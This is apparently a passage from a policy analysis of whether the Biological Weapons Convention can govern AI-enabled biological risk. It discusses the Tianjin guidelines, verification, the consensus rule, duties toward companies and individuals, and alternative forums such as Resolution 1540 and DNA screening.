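The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists are an example of a voluntary approach. They began as a proposal that China and Pakistan submitted in 2018. Tianjin University and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, an American research centre, then worked with the InterAcademy Partnership to turn it into a set of principles. They worked in close contact with the US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*. Scientists from 21 countries took part in the discussions. In September 2021 China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, sent the finished text to the Secretary-General.

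*Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China* (Zhang, 2021) reproduces the text, which has ten short guidelines and encourages scientists, research institutions and governments to build them into their own rules. Under the guidelines, scientists should know the relevant laws, consider security at every stage of their research and receive regular ethical training. When publishing research, scientists and journals should weigh its benefits against its possible misuse. Institutions should set up ways to monitor and reduce risks. The remaining guidelines cover matters such as the welfare of research participants, public engagement and international cooperation.

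The guidelines do not mention AI, but some of them fit a university group that trains a design model on virus genomes. The group would have to think about misuse from the start, since the guidelines call for measures against the misuse of biological "products, data, expertise or equipment". Under the guidelines, the university should oversee the project. The guideline on publishing research findings could also apply by analogy to releasing the model. But the guidelines do not specify any test that the group should run before release, or any result that should lead it to withhold the model.

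The guidelines hardly apply to a company that builds a general chatbot. Its engineers may never have worked in biology and would have little reason to think a code for bioscientists was meant for them. A government could use the guidelines as a starting point for rules on AI developers, but it would have to write nearly all the relevant detail itself.

China and Pakistan began pressing the states parties to adopt the guidelines in September 2021, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Pakistan Press BWC on New Guidelines*. In April 2022 they and their co-sponsors submitted a working paper, published by the United Nations, for that year's Review Conference. In it they declared their full support for the guidelines and argued that a science-based, broadly representative process could strengthen international biosecurity governance. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2022)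 told the conference that no broadly accepted international norms existed for promoting biosecurity in the life sciences, and presented the guidelines as a way to fill the gap. The United States, like China, supported endorsement in 2022.

By December 2025 the American position had changed. The US delegation said it could not accept a paragraph that endorsed the Tianjin guidelines and mentioned no others. CBW Events attributed the reversal to political change in Washington. The objection had some substance, since delegates had already cited the World Health Organization's guidance on responsible use of the life sciences and the standards of the International Organization for Standardization. Mentioning those documents too would have been an easy remedy, but in August 2026 the United States proposed deleting the sentence on the Tianjin guidelines altogether. This suggests that it had come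 to object to more than the missing references.

China had already compromised by then. An earlier draft asked states parties to "endorse" the guidelines, while the version they considered in August said "acknowledge", which China described as the furthest it could go. Iran wanted the weaker phrase "take note". Russia called its view "tangentially opposed" to the American one, without making clear what wording it preferred. The guidelines would remain voluntary under any of these wordings, and even the endorsement China originally wanted would give AI developers no new duty.

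## Whether the Convention is a suitable place to govern AI-enabled biological risk

The case against using the Convention to govern AI-enabled biological risk has five premises:

1. The Convention has no way to check whether states comply.
2. Decisions need consensus, so one state can stop everything.
3. States take their main decisions every five years, which is too slow for AI.
4. The treaty binds states, but companies and individuals build and use the models.
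5. The support unit has too few people and too little expertise.

Critics conclude that governments should put their effort elsewhere, but the premises for this conclusion come from different people, many of whom want to repair the Convention rather than abandon it. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, goes further and calls the demand for an international agreement on the subject "disconnected from reality". If he is right, moving AI to another treaty would not help either.

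### Checking compliance

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared five international security arrangements and concluded that the lack of verification had undermined the Convention. Its example is the Soviet Union, which secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) calls the treaty in effect a "gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings" and reports that some specialists increasingly think true verification may be impossible.

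Compliance with the Convention is hard to verify partly because living organisms reproduce and die. At a nuclear or chemical plant, inspectors can compare the material going in with the material coming out, and a shortfall may mean that someone has diverted some of it. That comparison does not work for organisms. Some microbes multiply overnight, as Krasny (2024) points out in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, so a count taken one day is a poor guide to the stock a week later. The International Science Council's *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) describes lists of dangerous pathogens and inspections of facilities as increasingly inadequate in an age of AI and new biotechnology. A newly designed virus may not be on any list, and designing it requires only a computer.

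States parties have drafted a plan for an open-ended working group, which any state party may join, to examine possible verification measures and their political, technical, legal and financial aspects. The group would meet for 20 days a year. The support unit estimated the cost at about $600,000 a year, roughly 30 per cent of the Convention's current budget, not counting any extra staff time.

By February 2026 there was a clear consensus that the 2027 Review Conference should create this group, according to CBW Events (2026). Delegates found it harder to agree on what the group could discuss and whether the results could be legally binding. On 21 August they settled almost all of the list of subjects by borrowing language from Article I (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026). They also broadly agree that verification would begin with governments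 declaring their relevant activities and an international body evaluating the declarations, but they have not agreed on what that body could do next.

The group would have about 80 working days before the Review Conference expected in 2032, and CBW Events hopes for substantive negotiations only after that. A working verification system therefore seems unlikely before the late 2030s.

The critics are right about the facts, but another forum would face the same difficulty. Wasil and colleagues expect that an international agreement on AI would also need effective verification. An inspector who found a design model on a government's computers would have as much trouble establishing its purpose as one who found a fermenter. States can also assess new science together without inspections, because that work depends mainly on published research and experts.

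### The American proposal for AI-assisted verification

On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement surprised specialists because the United States had rejected the draft protocol in 2001 and had mostly avoided the subject since. Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to Fluegel.

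Very little followed the speech. The passage took up less than two minutes of the 58-minute address, and the government published no paper to explain it, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026). In December, the American delegation submitted no working paper on it and instead held a lunchtime side event. The event's flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), lists "What exactly is AI?" as the first of three discussion questions.

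The main speaker, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their confidence-building reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect attacks and trace their source, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He did not raise verification until his last paragraph, and he did not connect it with AI. When a member of a non-governmental organisation asked how anyone would show that such a system worked, the speakers avoided the question.

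Fluegel, writing before the event, accepted that AI would not solve verification but thought the speech politically useful. He suggested that diplomats keep the US government interested by proposing other uses of AI, such as tools to help poorer countries with biomedical science and their confidence-building reports. That is sensible diplomacy, but it would not help solve the verification problem.

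AI could do some checking remotely. Georgetown Security Studies Review describes systems that would build a picture of a country's activities by analyzing the confidence-building reports together with public and commercial data in many languages. Such a system might detect a laboratory that appears in scientific papers but not in the government's report. This would suit states that keep inspectors out to protect commercial secrets.

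The data would have large gaps, however. By 9 December 2025, 117 of the 189 states parties had sent in reports for that year, and a state running a secret programme would try to leave no public trace of it. Even good data would rarely reveal a laboratory's purpose, and the Convention has no inspectors to visit sites that AI might flag.

CBW Events raised two further doubts. If governments trained a shared system on classified information, that information might leak. If nobody could see how the system had reached a result, states might not trust it, and a government implicated by the result would have an obvious reason to distrust it.

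### Consensus and the five-year cycle

In August 2025 some delegations complained that the consensus rule was becoming a veto, and CBW Events noted that the rule's strongest defenders included states that had recently blocked agreement. Russia's objections to how observers may take part limited the annual meetings of 2023, 2024 and 2025 to procedural matters. About a dozen delegations spoke about the objections in 2025, and none explicitly supported Russia. Iran used the consensus rule to weaken the outcomes of the 2016 and 2022 Review Conferences.

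Defenders reply that cooperation between states depends on consent. This argument has some force for AI, since a rule adopted over the objections of the United States or China would probably not affect the companies that matter most. A chair can also limit how much a single delegation obstructs the drafting. In December 2025 Meyer followed a Canadian suggestion and rejected any amendment that only one delegation supported. This speeds up drafting, but the same delegation can still refuse to adopt the finished report.

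Many states parties also accept the objection to the five-year cycle, agreeing that a brief review of science at each Review Conference is not enough. But they also meet every year, and under the compromise of August 2026 the science body would report annually. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) counted the new reporting schedule as measurable progress.

States that receive advice every year may not be able to make decisions every year, because the dispute over the annual meeting's powers was still unresolved in February 2026, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026). During an earlier discussion, a participant asked why the same states, often in the same room, could be trusted to decide correctly only once every five years.

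The two objections are stronger together. Annual reports would shorten the wait for advice, but a single state could still block the meeting meant to discuss them. AI companies release new models several times a year, so the Convention is a poor place to set technical limits for particular models. It is better suited to slower work, such as publishing assessments and agreeing on what every government should have in place. Blocking consensus also cannot suspend states' existing obligations.

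### How the treaty applies to states, companies and individuals

Much of the practical policy on AI and biology targets companies and laboratories. The prevention chapter of *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on American biosecurity (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), covers general-purpose AI models, biological data, biological AI tools and DNA synthesis. A company cannot join the Convention and so cannot break it, but its provisions apply to all activities within a state party, including those the government neither owns nor runs.

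Besides the ban in Article I, Articles III and IV matter here. Article III bans states from transferring biological weapons to anyone or helping others acquire them. Article IV requires states to take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" such weapons anywhere under their jurisdiction or control.

A state that uses a design model to develop a virus as a weapon violates Article I under the general purpose criterion. If it gives the virus to an ally or an armed group, it also violates Article III. Article IV is of little use here, since the government would be policing itself. A lawyer could dispute when work on a computer becomes development, because Article I bans "developing" weapons without mentioning research.

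Two papers that NTI published in November 2025 disagree about whether this definition is good enough. *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025) argues that technologies such as AI are outpacing the definition and proposes extending it to cover damage to infrastructure and threats that combine biology with computing. *The INTENT Framework* (2025) finds the definition resilient and identifies the difficulty of proving intent as the main weakness. The second paper is more convincing for a virus designed to cause disease, because such a weapon is already illegal and a new definition would not make it easier to find.

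A government does not violate Article I by allowing a company to publish a design model for medical research, since the model has a peaceful purpose and is not itself a biological agent. Article III requires states to make sure that relevant transfers, direct or indirect, go ahead only for permitted uses. States can do this for a shipment to a known customer, but when anyone can download a model, there is no particular recipient whose intentions an official could examine.

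Article IV is the more useful provision for this case. Its duty to prevent goes beyond punishing people afterwards, and Krasny includes regulation, guidance and education among the ways to fulfil it. A government could require the company to test the model before release, leave certain virus data out of its training, or give access only to approved researchers. But the article does not specify any of these measures. A government could pass a general law against biological weapons, do nothing about models and say it had complied, and no international body would check. The INTENT paper would help because it proposes indicators of negligence as well as misuse, and a careless company may have no bad intent.

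The third case is a private person who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon. The Convention does not bind that person directly, but Article IV requires the state to criminalize the attempt and try to prevent it. Proving the crime can be difficult because, as Krasny explains, prosecutors need evidence of conduct, such as concrete steps towards a weapon, as well as intent. A record of the conversation might help to show intent, but national law determines whether the company must keep it or report it to the police. Article III matters mainly if someone supplies the person with materials or technology, especially across a border.

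The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows why prevention is important. It worked on biological weapons for years without the security services noticing. Its release of anthrax in Tokyo killed nobody, partly because the cult had chosen the wrong strain. Governments cannot count on future groups making the same mistake if a chatbot can correct it.

The Convention already obliges governments to regulate companies and individuals, though critics are right that it does not regulate them directly. It lacks a common standard for how much governments must do about AI.

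### The unit's staff and expertise

The European Leadership Network's *Sounding the alarm on AI-enhanced bioweapons* calls the support unit "severely under-resourced". Krasny agrees that the unit would need far more staff and money to take on extra work.

The unit can bring in expertise it lacks. In November 2025, it organised an online briefing with UNIDIR on AI-driven design tools, according to UNIDIR's *How can the Biological Weapons Convention address the dual-use challenges* (2025). UNIDIR's *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a February 2026 briefing on the most advanced general AI systems. Lopez Conte reports two further discussions in August. These events can inform delegates quickly, but they do not produce an assessment that governments have agreed to use.

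Diplomats are also short of expertise. Before the 2022 Review Conference, several people and organisations taught delegates how scientific advice works. By February 2026, after routine changes of posting, CBW Events suggested that perhaps only a handful of those delegates were still attending. More staff in the unit would provide some continuity, but in December 2025 delegates put off deciding how many to add until they knew what new tasks the unit would have. This shortage is the easiest of the five weaknesses to fix because it requires money and no new legal powers, though the money still needs consensus.

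### Other places to govern the risk

If the Working Group fails in December 2026, some governments may look elsewhere. CBW Events heard individual delegates wondering about this in August and suggested the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons in war, as an obvious choice. The main alternatives differ in whom they cover and what they can require:

| Route | Membership or reach | Legal force | Speed |
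|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | 189 states | Binding ban, with general duties to prevent weapons | Slow for new decisions |
| 1925 Geneva Protocol | Nearly 150 states | Binding ban on use in war | Slow, since states would have to set up a process |
| Security Council resolution 1540 | All UN members | Binding duty to keep such weapons from non-state groups | Fast if no permanent member objects |
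| National law | One country at a time | Binding on companies and individuals | Months to years |
| AI safety institutes | A limited number of countries | Usually none of their own | Fast enough to test new models |
| Screening of DNA orders | Suppliers that take part | Voluntary unless national law requires it | Immediate for each order |

The Geneva Protocol's one practical advantage is that it has no counterpart to the Convention's Article X, so states could create a science body without also negotiating a cooperation mechanism. That body's advice might help investigators after an alleged attack. But the protocol does not ban development, the stage at which AI design models matter most.

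Resolution 1540, which the Security Council adopted in 2004, fits the chatbot case better than the Convention does because it deals with terrorists and other non-state groups. It also covers technology on national control lists, so a state could use it to restrict the export of a design model. The resolution leaves the details to each government, much as Article IV does, and any of the five permanent members could veto a stronger version.

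National law applies directly to companies. It can require tests, set penalties and order a model off the market, none of which the Convention can do. But a model that one country restricts may still be available from another. Having the authority to act also doesn't guarantee that a government will use it well. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the American system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain classes of threat.

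AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. They have the technical staff that the support unit lacks and can examine a model around the time of its release. But they usually depend on the developer's cooperation, and most of the Convention's members have no such institute. The United States and China, which have the leading developers, could also act together. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published in September 2026, described that month's meeting of their presidents as a chance to begin filling a "leadership vacuum" on AI and biological weapons. An agreement between the two countries could cover most of the strongest models, but other states would have no say in it.

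Screening works at a later stage, when companies that make synthetic DNA compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This can stop a dangerous order whether the design came from a chatbot, a design model or a textbook. Screening is less reliable for a new design that doesn't resemble any known dangerous sequence, and a buyer may find a supplier that does not screen. Governments could partly address these weaknesses by making screening compulsory, and Article IV already gives the Convention's members a legal reason to do so.
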